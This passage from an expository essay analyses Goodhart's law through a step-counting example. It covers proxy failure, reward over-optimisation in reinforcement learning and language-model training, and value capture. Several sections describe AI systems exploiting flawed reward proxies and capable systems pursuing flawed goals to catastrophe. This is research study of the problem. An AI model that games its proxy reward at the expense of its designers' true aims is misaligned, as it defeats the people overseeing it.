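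Someone who knew how the errors were distributed would not set such a high threshold. The harmful false belief is that errors at the top of the list are like errors in the middle. This mistake is easy to make because a small sample will probably contain no extreme errors.

### Extremal: the pattern holds only in the ordinary range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone learns how a proxy relates to a goal in ordinary conditions and then pushes the proxy to values where the relationship is different. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It also describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

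Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the holder has learned a simplified version that is accurate only in the range she has observed. Suppose that walking *x* thousand steps a day is worth *x* − *x*²/40 to Ana (another invented figure). She records benefits of 1.9, 3.6 and 5.1 from walking 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps a day. A straight line through the first and last points misses the middle one by only 0.1. If she extends the line to 30,000 steps, she will expect a benefit of 24.3. The true benefit is 7.5, less than the 10 she would get from 20,000.

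In the second, a change in regime, the relationship itself shifts beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, which changes the link between measured wind and storm damage. Similarly, Ana's records might be an excellent guide until her daily distance is long enough to inflame a tendon.

The breakdown can also involve a rare option whose score isn't especially high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small numerical example about a program that generates one of three outputs. The score is weighted 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature, and the third output has a lot of that feature.

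| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Among the first two outputs, which make up 98% of what the program generates, a higher score means higher quality. Someone who inspected 30 random outputs would more likely than not see only those two. If she then told the program to produce whatever scores highest, she would always get the third output, and average quality would fall from about 0.74 to 0.4. This is a proxy failure in the full sense, because she would have done better leaving the program alone.

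In each of these examples, the false belief is that the familiar pattern continues. If Ana knows the true curve, she stops at 20,000 steps. More realistically, she might know only that her records end at 6,000. Then she could raise her target gradually and check how she feels, though she would miss some benefit in the meantime if the pattern does continue.

If Ana stops early because she doesn't know what 20,000 steps would do for her, she believes nothing false. But the loss formula compares her with someone who has accurate probabilities, so any resulting loss falls under the factual part, along with losses from false beliefs. It would be harsh to say that her values had failed her, because she is responding sensibly to a lack of information.

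### Causal: moving the measure without moving the goal

Ana's step count and her health rise together because walking raises both. Suppose one evening she is 3,000 steps short of her target, so she sits and shakes the counter to make up the difference. She has raised the count without walking, which is what connected the count to her health.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart. The regressional and extremal variants can arise when someone only selects among existing options, but the causal variant requires an intervention. Suppose that 80% of people with high step counts are in good health, compared with 50% of people with low ones. An insurer can use these figures to predict who will make a claim, but Ana can't use them to predict what shaking her step counter will do. The penicillin model uses the probability of good health given an *action*, and shaking the counter doesn't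 change that probability. If she gives shaking an 80% chance of making her healthy, she has mistaken a correlate for a cause.

An intervention can break the connection at different points. Shaking the counter changes the measure directly, as does a teacher who alters her pupils' grades. Other interventions change an intermediate step. Getting fitter tends to lower a person's resting pulse, and a watch might calculate a fitness score from that pulse. A drug that slowed Ana's heart would then raise her score without making her fitter.

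The third possibility is that someone acts on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose results are correlated, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains all her pupils in that skill, their results on both tests may improve, but each result becomes a weaker predictor of the other. They point out that the overall outcome may be no worse than before.

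They also say that causal Goodhart "does not require any uncertainty" or any misunderstanding of the relationships involved, which seems to contradict the claim that it rests on a false belief. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, so building enough of them makes the original model inaccurate, whether or not the regulator foresaw this.

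But a regulator who foresaw the collapse would have allowed for it. She would keep building until the wind another windmill would take from its neighbours was worth as much as the windmill itself, and then stop. The old relationship between location and wind speed would still collapse, so there would be a Goodhart effect by their definition, but she would lose nothing through error because she had expected it.

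Manheim and Garrabrant attribute causal effects either to a mistaken or missing understanding of causes or to "simple lack of foresight". Lack of foresight can be an instrumental error, like Ana's in version B. A planner might know that windmills slow the wind and still forget to include this in her calculations.

If Ana were informed, she would not shake the counter for her health. She might still shake it because her employer pays a bonus for high counts. In that case, she is pursuing money by a means that works, even if it is dishonest.

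### Adversarial: other people respond to the measure

In adversarial Goodhart, the measure fails because other people have goals of their own and know what the holder is measuring. Sometimes the holder's own reward gives them a reason to exploit the measure, as the bounty on rats' tails did in Hanoi. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a possibly legendary bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

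In other cases nobody pays the other agents, and they take advantage of the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant offer a simple model in which the holder's measure is her goal plus some irrelevant quantity *X*, and the agent selects for *X* multiplied by his own goal. Suppose Ana chooses a physiotherapist by patients' ratings, which depend on skill plus charm. A company that runs clinics wants high fees, so it hires therapists for whom charm times fees is large, with each measured as its difference from the average. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, the company hires brusque, cheap therapists as well as charming, expensive ones.

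On its own, this hiring rule does little for the company, since it brings in cheap therapists as well as expensive ones. But Ana looks only at therapists with top ratings, and few of the brusque, cheap ones have them. The company uses her selection to get what it wants, because she ends up choosing from therapists who are mostly charming and expensive.

She wrongly believes that high ratings indicate what they would have indicated if nobody had been exploiting them. This is an ordinary factual error, because how other people respond to a measure is a matter of cause and effect. The officials in Hanoi made a similar mistake when they took a rat's tail as evidence of a dead rat.

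Outright deception works the same way. Suppose the maker of Ana's step counter wants to keep its customers happy, so it programs the device to show 10,000 steps when she has walked 8,000. Each day she stops 2,000 steps short of what she meant to walk. If she finds out, she can aim for a reading of 12,500 or buy an accurate counter.

Discovering a Goodhart failure doesn't always restore what the holder had before. A ministry of education may know exactly how schools drill for its test and still have no other test to use. Children may then learn less than they would if schools were more scrupulous. But the loss formula compares the ministry's action with the best one available, and the schools' behaviour helps determine which actions are available. If using the test is still the best policy, perhaps because measuring learning directly would cost more than it is worth, the ministry makes no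 error by keeping it.

Other people can also change what the holder wants. The maker of the step counter might add badges, streaks and congratulatory messages that lead Ana, after a year, to want a high count for its own sake. The maker may do this without telling her anything false. By the internal standard, her walking is then not an error, as in version C. At most, her decision to buy the device was one, if she wanted only health at the time and wrongly believed that the device wouldn't change her aims.

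This kind of change is easy to confuse with the effect of an ordinary incentive. In their model of cobra effects, Manheim and Garrabrant represent the incentive by adding the regulator's measure to the agent's goal, which is mathematically convenient. But the rat breeders of Hanoi presumably wanted money both before and after the bounty, and wanted tails only as a means to it while the bounty lasted. Ana's badges have had a more lasting effect if she would keep chasing the count after every reward for it had gone.

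### Over-optimisation in reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers have measured how far someone can optimize a proxy before doing worse at the actual goal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, a number calculated by a formula that the designer supplies. The formula rarely captures everything the designer wants, so the reward is usually a proxy.

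Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small artificial environments, such as grids to cross and branching trees to descend. For each environment, they generated a random true reward and a series of proxy rewards that differed from it to varying degrees. They then optimised the program's behaviour for each proxy under increasing pressure, from almost random to close to the best possible by that proxy, and recorded how much true reward the program earned at each stage.

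To compare environments, they rescaled the true reward so that the worst possible behaviour earns 0 and the best earns 1. They then measured the "normalised drop height", which is how far the true reward fell from its highest point to its value at full pressure. If the reward climbed to 0.8 and ended at 0.6, the drop height would be 0.2. They found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments. Because they generated the rewards at random, this figure is weak evidence of how often real designers would see the effect, but it shows that the effect can occur without an unusual set-up.

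The explanation is geometric. Every way of behaving in one of these environments corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and every reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward increases. Optimising for the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward increases at first as well. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it can't go any further that way, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each new face, where the point changes direction again.

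This looks most like the extremal variant, since the proxy is a good guide until the program approaches the limits of what is possible. Karwowski and colleagues show that a designer can avoid the drop by stopping early, as long as she knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In their experiments, this method always prevented the drop, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the limit might begin to fall. If she underestimates the angle, the method may not prevent the drop.

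More recent work concerns language models. To train one, a company typically asks people to compare pairs of answers, fits a reward model that predicts which answers they would prefer, and trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind this method, describes the resulting Goodhart failure as making decisions with a misspecified model. Even if the reward model is accurate on average, training can lead the language model to favour answers whose scores are much too high. Ana has a similar problem when she picks the top programme on the clinic's list, but training searches through far more options.

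In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true performance first rises and then stalls or falls as a language model moves away from its original behaviour. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback can slow this down, but the gains shrink with each round.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Let *n* be that number, and let *K* measure how far training has moved the language model from its original behaviour (its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original). In their theoretical model, the most that anyone can gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

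√min(log *n*, *K*)

Moving the model further therefore helps only until *K* reaches about log *n*. After that, the designer risks over-optimising unless she collects far more comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, 500 times as many, only about doubles log *n*.

They tested the formula using a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could calculate the "true" reward of any answer. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true reward. With the smallest model and noiseless comparisons, the square root of log *n* explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57.1% for *n* itself. But log *n* without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit very slightly better than the formula when the comparisons were noisy. The results are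 good evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They don't show whether human judges would produce the same pattern.

One step in their proof applies to the informed holder. Suppose the proxy gives each answer the true reward that someone should expect from it, given all the comparisons. Then for any way of using those comparisons to choose answers, the average true reward equals the average proxy reward. A designer with this proxy could maximise it without lowering the true reward she should expect. In the clinic example, she would be using a list that already showed 2 where the original showed 4. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, and a designer who underestimates the gap may optimise them too far.

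In all of this research, the aim belongs to the designer, and so would any error. Karwowski and colleagues knew that their proxies were flawed, as did Aouad and colleagues, so neither group was mistaken about them. They constructed situations in which a designer who trusted the proxy would act against her own aims. If we treated the program as the holder, with the proxy reward as its terminal aim, it would be succeeding, because it is still raising the proxy reward when the true reward falls.

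### Verdicts on the four variants

In the table below, the misinformed holder has the false belief in question and the informed holder has accurate probabilities. Both act sensibly on what they believe. An informed holder who planned badly would be making an instrumental error in any variant.

| Variant | Error required | Verdict when the holder is misinformed | Verdict when she is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
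| Regressional | Taking a high score at face value, or misjudging how large the noise can be | Factual error, which costs her something only if it changes her choice | No error, though she gets less than the score suggests |
| Extremal | Believing that a familiar pattern continues outside the range where she observed it | Factual error, and pushing the proxy further can make the goal worse | No error, because she stops where the pattern does |
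| Causal | Mistaking a correlate for a cause, or overlooking the effects of her own intervention | Factual error, and her effort is wasted or does harm | No error, though the old relationship may still collapse |
| Adversarial, by deception or gaming | Believing that the measure means what it would if nobody were exploiting it | Factual error | No error, though other people's behaviour may leave her with worse options |
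| Adversarial, by changing what she wants | None about the proxy itself, though she may fail to foresee the change | Factual error in taking up the proxy, judged by her earlier aims | No error by her present aims |

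## Is it a mistake to pursue a proxy knowing that it is imperfect?

An informed holder can often protect herself by allowing for her proxy's flaws, as Ana does when she discounts a high score or stops where her records end. But sometimes she knows that a proxy leaves out things she cares about and has no practical way to measure them, so she pursues the proxy anyway. For example, the members of a university department that rewards publications usually know that a count of papers doesn't measure how good the papers are.

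In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. He mostly works with a model without uncertainty, so nobody in the model has a false belief. Any harm from pursuing a proxy there doesn't come from a factual error.

### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Neth takes the model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, who wanted to know what happens when someone gives a machine an incomplete goal. A state of the world, *s*, is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature that bears on how good things are. Each feature has a lower bound, which is the lowest value it can take. There are also three functions:

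- *u*(*s*) is the true utility of the state, and it depends on all *n* features.
- *û*(*s*) is the proxy, and it depends on only some of them.
- *c*(*s*) is the cost of the state, which is feasible only if *c*(*s*) ≤ 0 and no feature is below its lower bound.

All three functions are continuous, and each increases with any feature it depends on when the others stay the same. So more of any feature is better but also costs more.

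Neth's example has two features, happiness and beauty. To apply it to Ana, let *x* be her stamina, which her step counter tracks fairly well, and let *y* be the condition of her joints, which she can't measure at home. Her true utility is *x* + *y*, her proxy is *x*, and neither feature can fall below 0. Her budget of time and energy is 20:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of stamina doubles what she spends on stamina, and the same goes for her joints. She does best by spending 10 on each, which gives *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64.

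Suppose she maximises her stamina instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the pursuit of a proxy settles on a feasible state where the proxy is as high as possible, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lower bound. If *y* were still above 0, Ana could let her joints get slightly worse. Her proxy would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on *y*, but she would free up part of her budget for a little more stamina. Her stamina therefore couldn't have been as high as possible.

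Ana therefore ends up with her joints at 0. They still use 1 unit of her budget, which leaves 19 for stamina, so *x* and her true utility are both about 4.25.

The proof doesn't depend on what true utility is like, so the theorem also covers proxies that people pursue only because they correlate with an aim. If Ana cared only about her joints, and pursued stamina because fit people tend to have good joints, she would still finish with her joints at 0. Neth suggests that this helps explain why correlations disappear when someone optimises for one of the correlated variables.

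The theorem describes only where the pursuit of a proxy ends in the long run, not the route or how long it takes. Suppose Ana starts at (2, 2), where her true utility is 4, and raises her stamina while keeping her joints as they are. She can reach (4, 2) before her budget runs out, which raises her true utility to 6. After that, she can gain stamina only at the expense of her joints, and she has to give up both remaining units of *y* for another 0.25 of *x*. If she never goes that far, the theorem gives her no reason to think that she has lost anything. Neth accepts this limit, though he thinks it would be foolish to hope that we will all be dead before our proxies fail.

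### When the omitted features matter enough

Letting a feature fall to its minimum isn't always a loss. In Neth's example, the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. A unit of budget adds twice as much true utility if it goes to *y* rather than *x*, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility. To show that pursuing a proxy does harm, we need a further assumption about how much the omitted features matter.

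Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used an assumption that Neth calls Compactness. Under this assumption, for any level of true utility, the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Roughly, someone who keeps moving in any one direction will eventually either exceed those resources or drop below that level.

Given Compactness, "Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that pursuing an incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility down to any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. If they optimise only for revenue and engagement, total utility rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level. The same happens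 if they optimise for any other two of the four.

Neth thinks Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall. Ana's example satisfies Compactness, but her joints can't get worse than 0, so if she starts at (2, 2) and maximises her stamina, she ends up with 4.25, slightly better than the 4 she began with. If her joints could deteriorate to −5, she would end up with about −0.68.

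Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true utility function that is bounded below. If Ana's utility could never go below some level, every feasible state would reach that level. But the feasible states extend downwards without limit, because any state worse than a feasible one is also feasible and Compactness leaves out the lower bounds on features. Neth illustrates this by applying an S-shaped function, with values between 0 and 1, to *x* + *y*. The new utility function ranks the states as before, and maximising *x* still leads to the same bad corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

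He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present state.

By the theorem, someone who maximises the proxy will miss the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and will eventually be worse off than if she had done nothing if Actual Balance holds. Squeezing the utility function affects neither condition, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others. Both conditions can therefore apply even if Ana can't put a number on her health.

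Her example satisfies Minimal Balance, since *y* is about 3.32 in her best state. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on where she starts. If she starts at (3, 3), her true utility is 6, which is higher than in any feasible state with *y* at 0, so the condition holds. If she starts at (2, 2), her true utility is only 4, so the condition fails. Of the two conditions, only Actual Balance guarantees a proxy failure.

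Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. This is plausible for a person in reasonable health, or for a department that already publishes some significant work. It is less plausible for someone whose situation is so bad that almost any improvement would be worth the sacrifice. A country suffering a famine might gain from maximising its food output even if it neglected everything else.

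### When measuring the aim costs too much

To decide whether measuring the true aim is worth the expense, Neth defines two kinds of loss. Let *s*₀ be the state the holder starts in and *s*\* the state where the proxy is highest:

ideal proxy loss = max *u*(*s*) − *u*(*s*\*)

actual proxy loss = *u*(*s*₀) − *u*(*s*\*)

The maximum is over all feasible states. Ana's ideal proxy loss is 6.644 − 4.248, or about 2.40. Her actual proxy loss is about 1.75 if she starts at (3, 3). If she starts at (2, 2), it is about −0.25, so she gains.

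Suppose a clinic offers to monitor Ana's joints closely enough for her to reach her best state. If the appointments reduce her utility by 1 unit, she ends up with 5.64 and should accept. If they reduce it by 3, she ends up with 3.64 and would do better to maximise her stamina, which gives her 4.25. Pursuing the true aim is worthwhile only if the resulting reduction in utility is at most the ideal proxy loss.

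So if the clinic costs 3 and Ana starts at (2, 2), she can knowingly settle for 2.40 less than the ideal without making an error. As with the ministry that has no better test, we should compare her choice with the options she has. She can't choose to bring both features to 3.32, because without the clinic she can't tell what state her joints are in. If she can only pay the clinic, maximise her stamina or leave things as they are, maximising her stamina is the best option.

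If she starts at (3, 3), the clinic is still too expensive, but leaving things as they are is worth 6. Maximising her stamina would leave her 1.75 worse off, and doing so knowingly would be an instrumental error. Pursuing a proxy has to be better than doing nothing. People sometimes defend a proxy by saying that the real aim is too expensive to measure, but that is at most a good reason not to measure it.

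A holder who can measure every feature they care about may still go wrong by weighing them badly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that increase with every such feature but make different trade-offs between them. If the features can't increase or decrease without limit, then for any feasible state in which no feature can improve without another getting worse, some proxy of this kind reaches its maximum at that state, however bad the state is by the holder's own values.

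In Ana's example, she would lose only about 0.17 by using a proxy that weights stamina twice as heavily as joints. But if it weighted stamina at least 19 times as heavily, her joints would end up at 0, as if she had left them out of the proxy. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but they don't prove that anyone is likely to adopt one.

### Stopping in time

Neth prefers a remedy he calls "chill optimization". The holder pursues the best proxy she can find, stops if true utility starts to fall, and looks for a better proxy. Ana would only need to notice whether her health as a whole was getting better or worse, without measuring her joints or putting a figure on her health.

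The table shows the true utility she ends up with under each policy, after subtracting the cost of the clinic.

| Ana's policy | Starting at (2, 2) | Starting at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 4 | 6 |
| Maximise stamina | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Pay 3 for the clinic and reach the best state | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Raise stamina, but stop when her health starts to fall | 6 | 6.58 |

Stopping in time is the best policy from either starting point, and from (3, 3) it gets her almost to 6.64. But these figures depend on her not neglecting her joints until her budget forces her to choose. If she neglected them from the start, her health might begin to fall at once, and she would have gained nothing by the time she stopped.

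Suppose that Ana has gone from (2, 2) to (4, 2) and her knees have begun to ache. She realises that more walking will do her more harm than good, and she could easily stop, but she carries on until she reaches 4.25. She is 1.75 worse off than if she had stopped. Her beliefs were accurate, so the whole loss is instrumental, as in version B.

The Ana who couldn't afford the clinic also knew that her proxy was imperfect, and she may have ended up in the same state. She made no error because she had no better option that she could recognise and take. Knowing that a proxy is imperfect therefore doesn't by itself make it a mistake to pursue it, but it is a mistake when the holder can see a better available way to serve her aims and doesn't take it.

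In practice, it can be hard to tell when things are getting worse, because, as Neth points out, the effects of pursuing a proxy may be delayed. Ana's cartilage might wear down for years before her knees hurt, and by then stopping may not help much. In that case her loss comes from a factual error rather than an instrumental one.

Neth also mentions the problem of working out why things are getting worse. Ana's health might be declining because of a virus while her walking is doing her good, in which case she would be wrong to stop. She might also expect to feel worse for a few weeks before she feels better. So someone who carries on while getting further from her aim hasn't necessarily made an instrumental error. To tell, we would have to know what she thought was causing the decline and how long she expected it to last.

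A more ambitious remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as how much true utility would increase if slightly more resources went to it. At (4, 2), for instance, Ana's joints are four times as sensitive as her stamina, so she should shift effort towards them. They prove that if the proxy always tracks the most and least sensitive features, and the rest stay constant, the holder will approach the best state. But as Neth objects, this requires the holder to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The proof also relies on Compactness.

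If the holder can't observe her true aim at all, she might still be able to decide in advance how far to pursue the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping method does this using an upper limit on how far the proxy diverges from the true reward, which a designer might estimate by occasionally paying experts to judge results. Because the method can earn less true reward than simply maximising the proxy, they recommend it mainly when avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

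Knowing that a proxy is usually right is not enough to set such a limit. Cross and colleagues imagine a program that controls two switches at a railway junction. The proxy rates the three safe settings exactly right, but it gives its highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains crash.

Another option is to limit the power of whatever pursues the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which an AI system that pursues a flawed goal will cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough, although random or simple behaviour would be safe. Under those conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Ana could do something similar by setting herself a maximum number of steps before she starts. She would need some idea of what the maximum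 should be, but she wouldn't have to notice the damage as it happened.

### Why coherence is not enough

Neth thinks these problems create a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply decision theory. A utility function that captured everything a person cares about would be too complicated to write down, but maximising a simpler proxy will eventually backfire if Actual Balance holds. He concludes that procedures for maximising some function are often self-defeating in the long run, and he applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good. The argument is weaker against people who revise their metrics and check the results, and Neth allows that using a proxy might be fine for someone who doesn't optimise too hard.

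Someone might hope to escape the dilemma by never writing down a utility function. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising some utility function. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that if Ana prefers walking to swimming and swimming to cycling, she also prefers walking to cycling. On this view, Ana will maximise her utility function without having to know what it is, as long as she keeps her preferences coherent.

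But the axioms place no restrictions on what that function is. Suppose Ana always chooses whatever gives her the most stamina. Her preferences are transitive and satisfy the other axioms, because she is maximising a utility function, *x*. They would also satisfy the axioms if she were maximising *x* + *y*. Testing her preferences for coherence therefore can't reveal that she is ruining her joints. Neth makes the same point about AI systems, which could obey all the axioms and still kill everyone.

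A holder who pursues her proxy sensibly may look less coherent than one who doesn't. If Ana walks more until her knees ache and then replaces some of her walking with swimming, an observer who thinks she is after steps will conclude that she has changed her mind. If she keeps walking until her joints are at 0, she will seem perfectly consistent. To see that she has made a mistake, the observer would have to know that she still cares about her joints. The observer can't learn this from her choices, because they would be the same if she had come to want only stamina.

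## What can the standard say once a proxy has become an end in itself?

In version C, Ana has come to want steps for their own sake, so her walk today involves no error by the internal standard, as long as she knows what it does to her knees. If something has gone wrong with her, it happened when she began to want steps as an end rather than a means.

### Mill on the love of money

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill describes the same change in people who love money. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, he writes, because its only worth is in what it will buy. But some people want to have it more than they want to spend it, and their desire for it keeps growing while they lose interest in the things it could buy. Mill explains this by association, since money helps people satisfy so many other desires that they come to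 desire money for itself. He thinks power, fame and virtue become ends in much the same way.

Mill does not regard this as a mistake. He thinks life would be a poor thing if people could enjoy only what they wanted from the start, and that acquired desires often bring more lasting pleasures than the original ones. He approves of them up to the point where they do more harm than good to the general happiness. The harm he mentions is what lovers of money, power and fame do to other people.

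Mill's theory still leaves room to criticise a miser by the miser's own aims. Mill believed that people ultimately desire only happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, so he had to count the miser's money as part of the miser's happiness. The miser, he writes, "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy by its mere possession". A miser who only thinks so is making a factual error. If he expects his savings to make him happy and they make him anxious and lonely, he was wrong about how to get the happiness he wanted. On this view, version C never fully happens. However much Ana loves her step count, she wants it as part of her happiness, and we can ask whether it makes her happy.

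In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that Mill had contradicted himself. Mill had argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, and then admitted that people desire money for itself. Calling money a part of happiness doesn't help much, since coins are not a pleasure, even if owning them causes some. If the miser wants two things, money and pleasure, he can keep the money and put up with the misery without making any mistake. So Mill can rescue the internal standard only if he is right about what everyone ultimately wants.

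Mill also describes a state that is easy to confuse with version C. People go on doing from habit what they once did for a reason, sometimes without noticing and sometimes against their deliberate preference. Suppose Ana sets out every evening because she always has, and would be relieved if someone hid the counter. Her terminal aims have not changed, so the standard can still be used to criticise her, as in version B. It stops applying only if she cares about the count itself.

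### Controlled use, application capture and wholesale capture

Nguyen's definition of value capture has three conditions. First, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, something in their surroundings, often an institution, presents them with a simpler version of those values, typically a number. Third, they adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Someone who borrows a value and then adapts it does not meet the third condition. Nguyen, for example, learned to love jazz from a friend but gradually worked out for himself what moved him in it.

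People can also use a metric without letting it dominate. Nguyen imagines a future activist for immigration reform who wants to attend a highly ranked law school because it would give her influence. She would accept a lower rank in exchange for better training in activism. Her interest in the ranking is instrumental, so the internal standard applies to it as usual. She might overestimate how much influence a high rank brings, or neglect to find out what the schools teach. Because her other values control how she uses the ranking, she would want to correct either error.

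In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person still professes her old value but uses a metric to judge whether she has achieved it. His example is an academic who says she cares about truth, wisdom and understanding, but judges an article's success by its citations and the rank of the journal. She then writes more articles like the ones that did well.

The verdict on her depends on why she does this. She may believe that the most cited articles contain the most understanding, which is a factual error like Ana's in version A. She may know better but go by citations because they are easy to count, which is an instrumental error. Or "understanding" may have become merely her word for being cited, so that the value she professes no longer affects what she wants. One way to find out would be to show her that her most cited article rests on a blunder. If she is dismayed even though the citations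 will keep coming, understanding is still among her aims.

Nguyen suspects that application capture is as common as wholesale capture. If he is right, the standard may apply to a large share of value capture. He has seen groups agree that they care most about something like fostering curiosity and then make their daily decisions by whatever clear metric was available. A critic can tell such a group that it is failing at what it says it wants.

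In wholesale capture, the metric replaces the value, and the person describes her values differently. Someone who chose a career for joy now cares only about the money and says so. By the internal standard, she is doing well as long as her salary keeps rising.

But a metric seldom replaces everything a person cares about. In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen writes that he went into philosophy because he loved large questions about meaning, morality and beauty. He then discovered a ranking of philosophy departments and another of journals. To climb them, he spent years writing narrow articles on technical questions, and he gradually lost his joy in the subject. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a summary of a podcast interview with him, he was so bored that he nearly left the profession.

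Nguyen's boredom mattered to him even while he was chasing the rankings, so he still had at least one aim that the rankings served badly. Ana may likewise love her step count and still dislike pain. We can therefore apply the standard by asking whether all this walking serves her present aims taken together. She is making a factual error even by her new aims if she underestimates how much her knees will hurt next year, but not if she has judged the pain correctly and thinks the steps are worth it.

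### False belief or changed aim?

Accounting researchers study a related tendency called surrogation, in which managers act as though a measure of their firm's strategy were the strategy itself. In experiments published in 2012, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found more surrogation among participants whose pay depended on one measure than among those whose pay depended on several measures of the same strategic goal.

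Several explanations could fit a result like this. A manager who pursues a customer satisfaction score at the expense of her customers might believe that the score and their satisfaction are the same thing, or she might know the difference but have stopped thinking about it. She might have come to want a high score for its own sake. Or she might just want the money, in which case the score is a good means to it. If extra measures reduce the effect, that is some evidence for a mistake in belief or attention, since a second measure could remind her that neither one is the whole goal. But a second measure also gives her less to gain from chasing the first, so the effect could shrink even if she only wanted the money.

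An experimenter could separate these explanations by no longer paying participants for the measure, showing them that it no longer tracks the goal, and seeing who keeps pursuing the measure. Those who stopped probably had a false belief or wanted the money, while anyone who continued with accurate expectations would have a changed aim, or perhaps only a habit. A short experiment would still be weak evidence about changes that take years.

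Nguyen relies on evidence from outside the laboratory. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened to American law schools after the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank them. Some schools had focused on serving poor communities nearby, work that the ranking did not measure. When such a school fell in the ranking, it quickly lost donations and applicants, and most schools eventually gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen points out that the administrators' values may not have changed, because the ranking left them little choice.

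Nguyen thinks the students were different. Espeland and Sauder read online discussions among applicants and concluded that most of them cared about the rankings directly, not just because employers did. Nguyen calls this a clear example of value capture. But an applicant who writes that she wants to attend the best school, and means the highest-ranked one, might want the rank for itself or might wrongly think it measures the quality of the education. Her posts would probably look the same either way.

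The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, raises a similar question. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry reports that governments became intensely concerned with their rankings although no concrete reward depended on them, which makes incentives a less likely explanation. Governments may still have held a false belief about the index, because the committee behind it published a long report on how much the index oversimplified, and hardly anyone paid attention.

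Nguyen explains the appeal of metrics in terms of both beliefs and desires. People more readily accept claims that are easy to take in, and numbers are familiar, so a ranking can seem more trustworthy than it is. Someone who adopts it for that reason has made a factual error. But metrics also let people enjoy knowing exactly what to do and how well they are doing, and make it easy to justify themselves to others. A person can adopt a metric for those benefits without believing anything false. She might also start with a false belief, learn the truth, and keep chasing the metric because by then she wants it for itself.

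### A model in which a means becomes an end

A changed aim can do great damage by the old one even if the change is small. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, demonstrate this with a model of an AI system whose reward function gives some reward to a means. The model has three states, which we can adapt to Ana by supposing that she wants to go walking in the hills with her sister:

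- An ordinary day is worth 0 to her.
- A day of hard training, which she dislikes, is worth −1.
- A day in the hills is worth 20.

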